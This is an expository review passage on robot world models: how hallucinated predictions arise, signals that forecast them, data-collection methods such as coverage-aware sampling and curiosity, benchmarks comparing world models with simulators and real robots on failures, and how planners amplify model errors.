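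In *Simulation Distillation*, Levy, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026) used 15 to 30 minutes of real data per task to correct models trained in simulation. On a Teflon-covered slope, their four-legged robot's model at first predicted that a foot would hold firm when it slipped. After the update, the model predicted the slip, and its average prediction loss on a held-out recording fell from 0.076 to 0.019. The simulated training data deliberately included mistakes and recoveries. In a simulated peg-insertion test, replacing this data with an equal amount of expert data cut the success rate from 90% to 10%.

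The sensors and the training objective also limit what a model can infer. Tan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Can Latent World Models Know?*, simulated a finger pushing identical-looking objects with different mass, drag and stiffness. They could read an object's stiffness from the model's internal activity only if they had trained the model to predict touch; giving it touch as an input was not enough. A model can also fail to use information present in its internal activity, or use it wrongly. They could read drag almost perfectly from one model's internal activity, yet that model predicted that objects with more drag would glide farther.

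Gathering new experience may be unsafe for a damaged robot, since every trial movement relies on a model that is already wrong. *Zero-Shot Adaptation to Robot Structural Damage via Natural Language-Informed Kinodynamics Modeling* (2026) avoids these trials by giving the dynamics model a written description of the damage. The training data must instead include many kinds of damage and their descriptions.

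## Predicting where a world model will go wrong across 210 simulated tasks

Developers who knew in advance where a world model would be wrong could ignore its predictions there or record more experience of those situations. Hansen and Wang (2026) released a model trained to study how far this is possible, in *MMBench2 World Model Checkpoints*. Their accompanying June 2026 paper, *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, proposes signals that identify likely bad predictions without using the true outcome, and uses one of them to collect new training data. They conclude that hallucination is "inherently a data coverage issue", a stronger claim than their experiments support.

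The training data, MMBench2, consists of 427 hours of simulated video from 210 tasks, including arm manipulation, walking, navigation and arcade games, with the action and a reward for progress at every step. Each task has a live simulator, so researchers can take an untried action and compare the result with the model's prediction. Its predecessor, MMBench, had only 4,000 expert demonstrations. Hansen and Wang expanded the collection to 65,600 episodes by adding random actions, periods with no action, expert actions with added noise or a reversed sign, and 1,400 episodes that people played with a keyboard. They often switched between behaviours within an episode so that the controller would stray into an unusual position and then recover. They trained the model on 200 tasks and held back the other ten.

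The model has 350 million parameters and follows the design of an earlier world model, Dreamer 4. A tokenizer with 100 million parameters compresses each image into 4,096 numbers and can turn them back into an image. A dynamics model with 250 million parameters predicts the next set of numbers from the previous sets and the action. It produces each prediction by refining random noise in eight steps.

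### Three kinds of hallucination

Perceptual hallucination arises in the tokenizer. If no training image contained a striped ball, for example, the tokenizer may blur the stripes or lose the ball altogether, and the dynamics model then has to work from the wrong scene. A standard measure of image accuracy is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values between 0 and 1, it is

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1 / mean squared error),

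in decibels. When the tokenizer compressed and restored images, it scored 38.3 dB on familiar tasks and 17.3 dB on unfamiliar ones, which corresponds to roughly 120 times the squared error.

In action-marginalized hallucination, the dynamics model predicts an average over possible actions instead of the result of the given one. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (Bateman, Yin and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Push-T, a simulated task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block to a target. After training on near-expert recordings, the paper's model predicted a scene closer to success regardless of the commands. To test for this, Hansen and Wang give the model actions from other recordings and divide the resulting error by the error with the correct actions. If this action-shuffle ratio is below 1.1, they count the actions as ignored. The ratio can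 also be close to 1 because the actions have little effect or because the model predicts everything badly.

Scene-diverging hallucination develops over a rollout, as the dynamics model reuses its own predictions. In *MEND*, Alrasheed, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026) show a simulated agent moving through a maze. By step 17, the model had placed the agent in a part of the maze that the agent never visits. Hansen and Wang compare each rollout with a still picture that repeats the last real frame. ΔPSNR is the rollout's PSNR minus the still picture's, and they count a rollout as divergent if ΔPSNR is zero or less.

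### Warning signals

The paper derives three signals from the model itself:

- For the tokenizer residual, pass a scene through the tokenizer and back, and measure how much it changes.
- For flow instability, measure how unsteady the dynamics model's estimates are as it refines noise into a frame. At each step, the model estimates the finished frame x̂ from the partly refined version z, and moves z in the direction (x̂ − z)/(1 − σ), where σ rises from 0 for pure noise to 1 for a finished frame.
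- For inter-seed variance, generate the same future K times from different noise and calculate (1/K) Σ‖z_k − z̄‖², where z_k is one prediction and z̄ is the average.

After normalisation, each signal had a Spearman correlation of about −0.80 with ΔPSNR. Spearman correlation compares rankings, so rollouts with stronger warnings tended to have less advantage over a still picture.

Hansen and Wang also measured how well the signals identify tasks with ignored actions or divergent scenes. The table gives the probability that a failing case scores higher than a non-failing one, where 0.5 is chance.

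| Predictor | Ignored actions | Divergent scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion in the scene | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance from the nearest training data | 0.814 | 0.731 |
| Number of training frames for the task | 0.596 | 0.534 |

The signals predict errors, but this doesn't show that poor coverage causes them. The most direct measures of coverage are the worst predictors of divergence. The frame count does little better than chance, though it is a crude measure because thousands of frames can show the same movement. The amount of motion in a scene isn't a measure of coverage, yet it detects divergence about as well as the three signals. This may be partly because divergence is defined by comparison with a still picture, which is hard to beat when little moves.

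The anonymous benchmark site RSI-Bench has since tested one signal, inter-seed variance, on other samples. *Label-Free Hallucination Prediction for a Pretrained World Model* reports a correlation of 0.571 on 300 sequences from 12 tasks. The test used only two random seeds, so the result doesn't contradict the figure of 0.80. AI agents that tried to design better predictors for the benchmark reached correlations of up to 0.858. The best predictor combined disagreement between samples with a replay test, in which the model predicts frames that have already occurred and a program checks them against the recording.

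A good ranking doesn't indicate how large the errors will be. *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) tested a robot world model whose uncertainty estimates ranked its errors correctly. But over long rollouts from four recordings, the average error was nearly eight times the average predicted standard deviation. A planner that penalises uncertain predictions would therefore underestimate the risk. Training can improve the scale of such estimates. *World Models That Know When They Don't Know* (2025) trained a model to estimate confidence for each part of an image, and the estimates were well calibrated. In one test, a green object appeared from nowhere in a robot's gripper, and the estimated uncertainty in that area was high.

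Inter-seed variance, like disagreement between separately trained models, can miss failures that were deleted from the data. It also rises when the outcome is random, even if the model is right. Alrasheed and colleagues avoid part of this problem by defining a hallucination as a predicted state that has negligible probability in reality, so a plausible alternative outcome doesn't count. But they tested their detector only in deterministic simulators, where each action has exactly one outcome.

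### Coverage-aware sampling

In ordinary training, every frame has an equal chance of selection. A task with n of the N frames in the dataset therefore supplies a fraction n/N of the training examples. Episodes in MMBench2 last from 25 to 1,000 steps, so with equal numbers of episodes, the longest tasks would supply 40 times as many examples as the shortest. Coverage-aware sampling balances the tasks:

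1. Choose one of the 200 training tasks, each with probability 1/200.
2. Choose a sequence from that task's recordings.
3. Update the model on the sequence and repeat.

Each frame of a task with n frames is now selected with probability 1/(200n). Hansen and Wang continued training the tokenizer and then the dynamics model this way, for 30,000 steps each. On held-out recordings from the same tasks, ΔPSNR rose by an average of 0.88 dB and the action-shuffle ratio rose by 0.29.

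Some of that gain could have come from the extra training. Cheung and He (2026), in *One-Step Prediction Fidelity Is a Poor Proxy for Planning Performance*, found that an added training objective, which appeared to improve another world model considerably, worked no better than five more epochs of ordinary training. The coverage-aware experiment has no run that continued ordinary sampling for both parts of the model, but it does have runs that balanced the data for one part and used ordinary sampling for the other. ΔPSNR rose by 0.42 dB with balanced data for the tokenizer and by 0.68 dB with balanced data for the dynamics model. If the two effects simply add up, extra training alone would have contributed

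0.42 + 0.68 − 0.88 = 0.22 dB,

or a quarter of the total. The same calculation for the action-shuffle ratio gives zero, so balancing the data probably does make the model respond more to actions.

Balancing the data across tasks doesn't balance the situations within each task. If a task has 1,000 successful grasps and one slip, the slip remains as rare among that task's examples. Cheung and He tried rebalancing within Push-T, where their model predicted and planned worse when the block started in a sparsely recorded position. They raised the share of such examples from 27% to 44% without changing the total amount of training. This didn't detectably change block-position error or planning success in the sparse regions, although a secondary measure of prediction error fell by 6.7%. Repeating a few rare examples evidently helps less than adding new ones.

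Rebalancing also cannot make up for tasks missing from the training data. On the ten tasks that Hansen and Wang held out of training, ΔPSNR was −12.4 dB before coverage-aware training and −12.5 dB afterwards.

### Curiosity-driven data collection

To fill these gaps, they turned to curiosity, an established idea in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error. In 2017, Pathak and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching situations that it predicted badly. But such an agent can get stuck watching something random, such as static on a screen, because it never becomes predictable. Burda and colleagues (2018) instead measured novelty by training one network to copy the outputs of another with fixed random weights, since the copy is usually poor on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Pathak and colleagues rewarded disagreement between several models, which should fall once they have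 all learned the same average outcome. In 2020, Sekar and colleagues searched for disagreement inside a world model, so an agent could plan a route to unfamiliar situations instead of finding them by accident.

Hansen and Wang use the normalised tokenizer residual as the reward:

1. Generate candidate sequences of actions and have the world model predict their results.
2. Score the predictions by the residual, then generate new candidates similar to those with the highest scores.
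3. Carry out the best sequence in the real simulator and record what happens.
4. Fine-tune the tokenizer and dynamics model on the new recordings.

They collected 50 episodes for each of ten familiar and ten unfamiliar tasks, and did the same with several other sources of data. After fine-tuning, a planner used each model to attempt the tasks. The results on the unfamiliar tasks were:

| Source of the new episodes | ΔPSNR (dB) | Action-shuffle ratio | Task score (0 to 1) |
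|---|---|---|---|
| No new data | −12.5 | 1.29 | 0.276 |
| No actions | 0.7 | 1.55 | 0.163 |
| Random actions | 2.7 | 2.00 | 0.228 |
| Curiosity | 3.0 | 2.00 | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | 2.8 | 2.04 | 0.362 |
| Human play | 3.9 | 2.42 | 0.362 |
| All of these combined | 4.0 | 2.34 | 0.390 |

Data collected by curiosity produced 90% of the task score that expert or human data did, without requiring an expert or a person. It was only slightly better than data from random actions for prediction, so most of its advantage was in planning. That advantage is uncertain because the scores come from only three episodes per task. On the ten familiar tasks, recordings with no actions raised the score from 0.256 to 0.316, while random actions raised it only to 0.286. There is no obvious reason why inaction would be more informative, so differences of this size may be noise.

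Better prediction did not always improve planning. Random-action data raised ΔPSNR by about 15 dB on the unfamiliar tasks but reduced the task score from 0.276 to 0.228. One possible reason is that the planner starts its search from actions suggested by a small policy network that imitates recorded actions. If fine-tuning changed that network too, random data would have given the search a worse starting point and expert data a better one, regardless of any change in the dynamics model. Cheung and He found a similar disconnect in Push-T, where prediction error fell by a further 15% after the first epoch of additional training, but its correlation with planning success was almost zero.

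Most of the improvement in prediction on the unfamiliar tasks depended on fine-tuning the tokenizer. With random-action data, fine-tuning only the dynamics model left ΔPSNR at −11.3 dB, and fine-tuning both parts raised it to 2.7 dB. Wan 2.1, a tokenizer trained on far more video, reconstructed the unfamiliar scenes at 36.6 dB without any fine-tuning. Training a tokenizer on ordinary video without recorded actions can therefore make up much of the shortfall in handling unfamiliar scenes. In other models, the tokenizer is a minor source of error. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports a squared error of at most 0.00043 for compressing and reconstructing images, compared with 0.011 to 0.034 for full world-model rollouts.

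Curiosity can also collect the wrong data. Bateman and colleagues started with 3,000 expert demonstrations of Push-T and added 500 episodes collected with the 2017 curiosity method. The model's score for predicting the position of the robot's pusher fell from 0.267 to 0.222. Their own method raised it to 0.485, more than a model trained on 300,000 expert episodes achieved (0.275). Their reward has two parts. One favours states that matter for the intended use and are rare in the data. The other is

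log q(a | s, s′) − log β(a | s),

where β is the probability of action a in state s under the existing data, and q is its probability once the next state s′ is known. The reward is high for an action that was unlikely beforehand but easy to identify from its result. Random static earns nothing from this part of the reward, because it gives no clue to the action. They suggest that the other methods recorded situations too far from the demonstrations for the model to connect the two. They did not test the tokenizer residual, so whether it has the same problem is unknown.

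A warning signal can also help choose among recordings that already exist. *ConfAL-WM* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trained a small network to estimate the confidence of a 2.3-billion-parameter world model, then selected more recordings from the simulated tasks where confidence was low. With 40% of the available recordings, this beat random selection on all nine measures of video quality. It also beat selecting the recordings with the largest actual errors on eight of the nine, so the worst predictions are not necessarily the most useful to train on. In shorter runs with different amounts of data, confidence-based selection was better on every combined measure at 10%, but results were mixed at larger amounts.

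### Coverage and other causes

Experiments that change coverage while keeping the amount of data fixed are better evidence of cause than a correlation, and several have found a clear effect. *Beyond Validation Loss* (2026) trained two models, each on the same 200 expert demonstrations plus a different set of 1,000 policy rollouts, including failures. One set came from an earlier version of the policy that behaved in more varied ways, and the model trained on it had lower error at every prediction length on both tasks. In *DLO-Anything* (2026), a study of ropes and cables, increasing the number of kinds of robot motion from one to eight reduced the average error from 3.32 to 2.33 cm, with the number of scenes fixed at 12,000.

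Ordinary tests may not show the benefit of training on alternative actions from the same situations. *pico-WAM* (2026) compared models trained with and without this data. Their errors were similar on recorded expert actions, but on random actions the models trained with the alternatives had roughly a third of the error. A developer who tested only on held-out demonstrations would have seen little reason to collect the extra data.

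Bateman and colleagues prove a related limit. They measure how much a model's predictions improve when it receives the action, and show that

improvement from knowing the action ≤ I(A; S′ | S).

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the action A and the next state S′, given the current state S. It measures how much knowing the action helps predict the next state once the current state is known. If operators always take the same action in a given state, this quantity is zero, and a model of any size can match the data while ignoring the action. Both sides of the inequality use the same mix of states and actions, so the proof doesn't rule out that a model with suitable built-in assumptions could correctly predict the results of unrecorded actions.

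Poor data coverage is one cause of hallucination, but changing the model also makes a large difference, even with the same data. *World Action Models are Zero-shot Policies* (2026) tested both factors with a model that predicts video and robot actions together. Replacing 500 hours of repetitive data with 500 hours of diverse data raised its score on unfamiliar tests from 33% to 50%. Using 5 billion parameters instead of 14 billion lowered the score from 50% to 21%, and the smaller model was prone to visual hallucinations that led to wrong actions.

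Zholus and colleagues found a similar effect of size in models trained on a single mixture of robot data. Smaller models blurred the contact between gripper and object, and their planners often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. Only models with at least 2 billion parameters kept the gripper closed. The smaller models didn't learn this even though the recordings contained enough information. The effect of coverage can also depend on model size, since a larger model may learn from rare examples that a smaller one averages away.

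Long rollouts also add errors. A model that normally receives real frames in training may predict poorly from its own slightly wrong ones. When Zholus and colleagues extended the rollouts in the last phase of training from 2 steps to 10 and included sharper images, planning around an obstacle improved markedly, even though the underlying recordings were the same.

Partial observation is harder to fix by collecting more data. As with the box on rubber or ice, the model needs another sensor or a record of recent pushes to tell which condition applies. If that missing information counted as a coverage gap, almost any error would too, and the claim that hallucination is inherently about coverage would explain very little.

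Hansen and Wang acknowledge that they studied only one model size and only simulated tasks, so their results may not carry over to billion-parameter models or to real robots with noisy sensors and partial views. Liu and colleagues used a model more than six times larger, but they also ran their selection experiments in simulation. Curiosity is harder to use on a real robot that plays without supervision, because objects can break and someone may have to reset the scene.

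## Seven robot world models tested on how policies fail

Laboratories that want to test policies inside a world model usually check the model by comparing policies' success rates in it with their success rates in reality. This comparison ignores how the failed attempts went wrong. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that has to put a cloth in a basket. In the reference run the robot drops the cloth, while inside a world model the same policy tries to grasp the basket. Both runs count as failures, but the first suggests a weak grasp and the second a misread instruction, so a developer who relied on the model would try to fix the wrong skill.

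Zhang and colleagues compared seven world models with reference environments, whose outcomes they treated as correct. Five policies attempted 20 tasks in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator of two-armed robots, and three policies attempted ten tasks in LIBERO, a simulator with a single arm. They also tested six of the models against a real humanoid robot, the Unitree G1, on two tasks with four versions of a policy for each. Every policy made 50 attempts at each task in the reference environment. They then started the same policy inside each world model from the same first image, robot position and instruction. From then on, the policy responded to generated images, so an error in an image could lead it to choose different actions.

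Even a perfect copy of a simulator would not reproduce every failure, because the policies' behaviour is partly random. To measure this variation, the policies were run twice from the same starting scenes in both simulators. The agreement between the first and second runs indicates how closely a nearly perfect world model should agree with the simulator.

### The type and stage of each failure

Two experts assigned a type and a stage to every failure. In a planning failure, the robot chooses the wrong target or the wrong order of steps, such as closing a cabinet before putting the object inside. In an execution failure, it attempts the right step but physically fails, for example by closing its gripper beside a mug. The stage is the part of the task, such as grasping or placing, where the decisive error first occurred.

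Two measures compare how often failures of each type, and at each stage, occur in the world model and in the reference attempts. Suppose 10% of a policy's reference attempts end in planning failures and 30% in execution failures, while the world model gives 25% and 20%. The differences are 15 and 10 percentage points, and the type-frequency error is their average, 12.5 points. On RoboTwin, this error ranged from 15.9 to 33.5 points across the seven models, compared with 6.1 for repeat runs. For stages, Zhang and colleagues add up the differences instead of averaging them. The total was 63 to 82 points for the models and 9 for repeat runs. The stage error is also high when a model predicts too many failures, even if it places them at the right stages.

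The other measures are correlations between policies. If one policy fails at grasping more often than the others in the simulator, it should also do so in the world model. Zhang and colleagues calculated these correlations separately for each task and then averaged them. The RoboTwin results were:

| World model | Success rate | Failure type | Failure stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat runs in the simulator | 0.942 | 0.814 | 0.903 |
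| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.402 | 0.052 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | 0.239 | −0.004 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.191 | 0.095 |
| A2World | 0.043 | 0.134 | −0.061 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.011 | 0.045 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | 0.023 | −0.046 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.102 | −0.123 |

With only five policies per task, these figures are noisy. Even if a model's success rates were unrelated to the true ones, its average correlation over 20 tasks would typically differ from zero by about 0.11. By that standard, only DW05 and GE-Sim clearly help to identify the better policies. The models rank in nearly the same order on success rates and failure types, so the two abilities seem to be related. But even DW05's results for the stage at which policies fail have almost no correlation with the simulator's.

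One RoboTwin task was to arrange three blocks by size. In the simulator, a policy called FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of attempts and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, these figures were 6% and 46%. The total for failures with an identified stage differed much less, at 88% of attempts in the simulator and 76% in DreamDojo. For all five policies, the most common failure was in grasping in the simulator but in placing in DreamDojo. BWM matched the simulator's 66% grasping figure for FastWAM, but it predicted that every attempt would fail.

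The results on LIBERO and the real humanoid were also weak. On LIBERO, stage correlations ranged from −0.271 to 0.228, compared with 0.680 for repeat runs. On the humanoid, the correlations depended heavily on the task. A2World had the highest correlation for sweeping up trash (0.467) and the lowest for collecting clothes (0.055). Each task had four policy versions and there were no repeat runs on the humanoid, so it is hard to say how much of this difference is due to chance.

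### Scene changes that turn success into failure

Developers also need to know when a policy stops working. Zhang and colleagues moved, rotated or resized one object in small steps and ran the policy ten times at each step. Two neighbouring steps became a candidate pair if their success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. The team selected 60 pairs on RoboTwin and measured success at both steps again with ten new runs, so that chance results in the search would not exaggerate the differences. They then ran the same policy ten times at each step of the pair inside every world model.

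The first test was whether each model predicted the right direction of change. The best scores were 68.5% for position, 59.0% for orientation and 75.8% for size, and no model was best at all three. Repeat runs scored between 95% and 100%. Random guessing would get about half the directions right, but a model that predicts no change gets no credit. This is partly why some scores were as low as 26%.

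They also measured the error in the size of the predicted change in success rate. In one case, a policy had to pick up a bottle that the researchers had rotated from −60° to −80° relative to its original orientation. In the simulator, success fell from 100% to 0%. Four models predicted that success would rise, and one predicted no change. Only A2World and GE-Sim predicted a fall, each of just 20 percentage points. A developer using either model would learn that the rotation makes the task harder, but not that it makes the policy fail every time.

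Across all 60 pairs and seven models, the predicted change was smaller than the true one in 400 of 420 comparisons. Part of this imbalance is unavoidable because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs with large changes. When true success falls from 100% to 0%, the predicted fall can be too small but not too large. The comparisons are also not independent, because all the models were tested on the same pairs. The average errors, which ranged from 46 to 72 percentage points depending on the model and the kind of change, are better evidence of a problem.

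In repeat runs, the corresponding errors were only 0.5 to 2 points, which is surprisingly close agreement between sets of ten runs. If the true success rate is 50%, two independent sets of ten runs typically differ by about 20 points. Either success rates were almost always near 0% or 100%, or the runs were not fully independent and the baseline overstates how repeatable the simulator is. In both cases, the models' errors are much larger than chance would produce even with fully independent runs.

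A model fine-tuned on expert recordings can predict too many failures as well as too few. In a LIBERO task, a policy had to put a book in a caddy, and its true success rate fell from 100% to 70% as the book's angle increased from 40° to 50°. Three models predicted 0% success at both angles. In another task, DreamDojo predicted that the robot would fail to grasp a soup can in at least 98% of attempts, while the true failure rates for the three policies were 18% to 36%. One possible reason is that distorted images cause a policy to make mistakes that it would not make with real ones.

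### Commands that should fail

When a policy responds to generated images, it is hard to separate a wrong prediction from a change in the policy's own actions. Yang and colleagues avoid this by fixing the commands in advance. Their benchmark from May 2026 tests for the optimism bias described earlier. They take commands that complete a task on the GR-1 humanoid robot and alter them in one of six ways:

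- halve the grip commands from 40% of the way through
- open the hand while it carries the object
- shift the hand's movements earlier, so that it lets go too soon
- shake both arms during contact
- tilt the wrists by 0.8 radians, or about 46°
- extend the arm's approach by 30%, so that it overshoots the object

Some of the tested models take text instead of motor commands, so they received a written description of the same fault, such as a robot releasing an apple before reaching the crate. A vision-language model then judged seven frames from late in each generated video, and the majority of those judgments determined whether the failure still occurred. The failure-preservation score is the percentage of cases in which it did, so a low score means many hallucinated successes.

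Failure-preservation scores ranged from 12.8 to 87.2 across the 12 model configurations. Further training on GR-1 recordings, which consist mainly of successes, raised the 2-billion-parameter DreamDojo's task-completion score on ordinary tasks from 14% to 92% but lowered its failure-preservation score from 48.7 to 23.1. Using a larger model did not help, since the 14-billion-parameter version scored 12.8 both before and after this training.

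These numbers may be unreliable because Yang and colleagues assume that the altered commands fail, but a robot with half its usual grip might still hold an apple. The tests of verified failures in *World Models Dream of Success* don't have this problem. Nearly all the scores are also multiples of 1/39, which suggests about 39 test cases per model, too few for a ten-point difference to mean much.

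The larger DreamDojo's results are also odd. Before the extra training, it completed only 18% of ordinary tasks, yet its failure-preservation score implies that it showed success in 87% of the sabotaged ones. The two scores aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests and judging procedures, but a model is unlikely to succeed far more often with bad commands than with good ones. The judge may have counted some videos as successes because they resembled the video generated from the unaltered commands. In that case, the test partly measures whether a model responds to its commands at all, which is important but different from predicting success.

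Wan 2.1, a text-prompted video generator, scored highest, at 87.2. Its prompts stated the fault outright, which is an easier test than working out from joint commands that the hand will open too early. It also completed only 58% of ordinary tasks, and a model that often fails anyway can preserve failures without modeling their causes.

### Arms and the objects they touch

Duan and colleagues record a real run, replay its commands inside a world model from the same first image, and compare the two videos. The real video shows whether an action failed, so they don't have to assume that it did. Their benchmark contains 335 episodes of picking up fruit, hanging towels, pouring water and opening or closing drawers. In the episodes that people controlled or performed by hand, about 40% of the individual attempts failed.

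Each model received separate scores for the position of the robot arm and the position of the object. During the first 30 seconds of episodes on the main robot, IRASim scored 78.8 out of 100 for the arm and 29.1 for the object, while Cosmos 3 scored 89.4 and 45.4. The arm scored higher than the object for every model tested, with every robot and with human hands.

This gap is expected, because the arm's path depends mostly on the commands, while the object's path also depends on contact, friction and weight. But whether a task succeeds usually depends on what happens to the object. In one prediction of a robot closing a set of drawers, the arm closely followed its real path, and the alignment score was 80.8. But one drawer stayed open in the prediction, while all of them were closed in reality, so the score for the physical outcome was zero.

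Predictions also got worse over time. In episodes of about two minutes, DreamDojo's overall score fell from 50.6 over the first 30 seconds to 27.1 over the full length. GE-Sim's score fell less, from 73.9 to 63.3. A world model adequate for testing one grasp may therefore be unreliable for a task with several steps, such as arranging three blocks.

### Agreement with success rates on real robots

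Other researchers have reported much better agreement than Zhang and colleagues found. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested three policies on four real tasks. Across the 12 combinations, the correlation between success rates in its world model and on the robots was 0.95. With the same policies and tasks, it was 0.33 for Ctrl-World and 0.67 for Cosmos 3 Nano. ProWorld's model predicts several camera views and the robot's joint positions together, so the policy receives all the inputs it would have on a real robot. Yin and colleagues found a similar correlation, 0.88, for PlayWorld. Google DeepMind has also reported useful agreement with real outcomes when it tested Gemini Robotics policies in a simulator based on its video generator, Veo.

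*GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares individual runs instead of success rates. Its benchmark has 2,989 real recordings of eight kinds of task, and roughly half the recordings come from policies that sometimes failed. More than 100 teams submitted world models to a public competition based on the benchmark. Human judges compared each generated run with the matching real one and gave it 0 to 3 points. A run with the correct outcome got 3 points if its images and motion were realistic and 2 if they weren't. A run with the wrong outcome got 1 or 0 by the same test.

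This is a stricter test than comparing success rates, because a false success in one run can't cancel out a false failure in another. Ma and colleagues report that their own model outperformed strong existing models by 14.9% on their main measure of agreement. They also found that some common measures of video quality are misleading. Background stability, for example, correlated at −0.45 with the judges' scores, because a video in which nothing moves has a perfectly stable background.

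They found that visual quality predicts a model's score well, with a correlation of 0.78. This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who conclude that visual quality is a poor guide to whether a model follows its commands. The discrepancy arises partly because the judges awarded points for visual quality as well as for the outcome, which made some correlation inevitable.

The high correlations also depend on how researchers combine tasks. Wang and colleagues calculated one correlation across all 12 combinations of policy and task, while Zhang and colleagues calculated a separate one for each task. Pooling tasks can hide ranking errors. Suppose two policies succeed in 80% and 90% of attempts at an easy task and in 10% and 20% of attempts at a hard one. If a world model predicts 90% and 80% for the easy task and 20% and 10% for the hard one, it ranks the policies wrongly on both, but the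 pooled correlation is 0.96 because the model correctly predicts which task is harder. ProWorld's 0.95 and DW05's 0.597 therefore measure different things, although this doesn't show that ProWorld makes such ranking errors.

### Good rankings with the wrong explanation

A world model can also rank policies correctly within a single task and still predict the wrong kind of failure. Suppose three policies drop a cup in 20%, 40% and 60% of real attempts and otherwise succeed. In the model, they never drop it, but they reach for the wrong cup in 20%, 40% and 60% of attempts. The success rates match, but a developer relying on the model would work on teaching the policies to recognise cups when the problem is their grip.

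Opposite errors can also cancel out. Suppose a policy fails in 40 of 100 real attempts, and the model predicts success for 20 of those failures and failure for 20 of the successes. The model still gives the correct success rate of 60%, even though it is wrong about 40 of the 100 attempts.

The results of Duan and colleagues suggest how this might happen. A weak policy often moves the arm to the wrong place, and world models predict arm movements fairly well. The model's predictions may therefore show that the policy is weak even if they are wrong about what happens once the gripper touches something. This explanation is plausible, but nobody has tested it directly. A model can also predict the right outcome but the wrong movement. In one example from Duan and colleagues, the model correctly predicted that the robot would grasp a yellow towel, but the predicted movement of the arm and towel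 was so far from the real one that it scored 9.7 out of 100 for alignment.

Even when the ranking is right, the success rates themselves can be too high. Before Wang and colleagues added simulated failures to their training data, the line that best fitted their results was

success in the model = 0.76 × real success + 18.4,

in percentage points. A policy that succeeded in 20% of real attempts would seem to succeed in about 34%, and a policy that never succeeded would seem to succeed in 18%. The correlation was nevertheless 0.93, because a correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, not whether the line is the correct one. Such a model could help choose the best of several policies, but it would be a poor basis for deciding whether that policy is safe to use.

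### Whether missing failures are the cause

These benchmarks measure whole systems, so a poor score doesn't show that the training data is responsible. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models for 60,000 steps on the same expert recordings for each environment. The shortage of failures in those recordings might explain why every model did badly, but Zhang and colleagues did not test this by training a second version of each model with failures included. The models also differed in their earlier training, their design, and the software that converts a policy's commands into a form the model can use. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not isolate any of these parts.

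The test by Yang and colleagues comes closer, because it compares the same model before and after training on mostly successful recordings. But no version received the same amount of training on a mixture of successes and failures, so the model could have become worse at preserving failures because it was specialised for one robot. The results of Duan and colleagues also point to other causes. Their training data for the main robot deliberately included failures, but the models still predicted objects much less accurately than arms.

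The most direct evidence comes from Wang and colleagues, who trained their model with and without simulated failures. They replayed successful simulated runs with changes that made the gripper miss, and recorded what happened to the objects. The simulated recordings made up 71 of about 6,500 hours of training data. Adding failures raised the correlation with real success only from 0.93 to 0.95, but it changed the fitted line to

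success in the model = 0.82 × real success + 10.5.

A policy that succeeds in 20% of real attempts would now seem to succeed in about 27%, instead of 34%. In the generated videos, a gripper that missed a banana now left it on the table. A small amount of failure data therefore seems to reduce hallucinated success, even when the failures come from a simulator and the test is on real robots. However, about half of the original overestimate for weak policies remained, and the size of the improvement is uncertain because there were only 12 combinations of policy and task.

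## Planning with a model that has seen too few failures

A world model's wrong prediction produces a misleading score when a laboratory uses the model to test a finished policy, but in planning it can change what the robot does. Because a planner picks the action with the best predicted result, an error that makes a bad action look good makes the robot more likely to take it. An error that makes a good action look bad does less damage, as long as another good action is available.

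Suppose a robot can pick up a cup by the side or by the rim. The side grip succeeds 80% of the time, and the model predicts 80%. The rim grip succeeds 30% of the time, but the model predicts 90%. The planner therefore always chooses the rim grip, and the robot succeeds 30% of the time instead of 80%. If 99% of the recorded grips were side grips, the model's average error on the recordings would be only 0.6 percentage points, so an ordinary test would barely reveal the problem.

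Searching over more candidate actions makes this worse. Suppose none of the candidates would work, but the model has an independent 1% chance of wrongly predicting success for each one. The chance that at least one looks successful is about 10% with 10 candidates and over 99% with 500. Training a policy inside the model carries the same risk, because training reinforces any action with a high predicted reward.

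### How much the error can grow

For each combination x of a situation and an action, let d(x) be its share of the training data, p(x) its share of the planner's visits, and e(x) the model's error, which is never negative. Suppose the planner visits no combination more than C times as often as the data does, so that p(x) ≤ C d(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by e(x) and adding up gives

Σ p(x) e(x) ≤ C Σ d(x) e(x).

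The average error during planning is therefore at most C times the average error on the data. If the error on the data is 1% and C is 50, the error during planning can reach 50%.

The error reaches that limit if the model is completely wrong in 1% of the recorded cases and right in all the others, and the planner spends half its time in that 1%. The error would be much lower if the planner's extra visits were to situations the model predicts well. But a planner that searches for high predicted rewards tends to choose actions whose rewards the model overestimates, so the worst case is more relevant than it would be for a planner that chose at random. If the planner reaches a situation that is missing from the data, d(x) is zero and no finite C exists, so the bound doesn't limit the error.

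### A rare loss that the model never samples

A model can also be right almost every time and still recommend a terrible action. Suppose a robot saves a little time by carrying a full glass over an expensive machine. The shortcut gains 5 in 99% of cases and loses 1,000 in the other 1%, so its expected value is

0.99 × 5 − 0.01 × 1,000 = −5.05.

A model whose training data contains no spills reports +5.

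A cautious planner might sample many futures for each action and judge the action by the worst of them. If the model assigns the spill its correct probability of 1%, 100 samples will include at least one spill 63% of the time, and it takes about 300 samples to raise that to 95%. If the model assigns the spill a probability of zero, even a million samples will include no spills, and the worst outcome among them will still be +5.

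Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, search for bad futures instead of waiting for them to turn up. Their planner looks for the action a that solves

min over a of [max over ε of cost(future produced by a and ε)].

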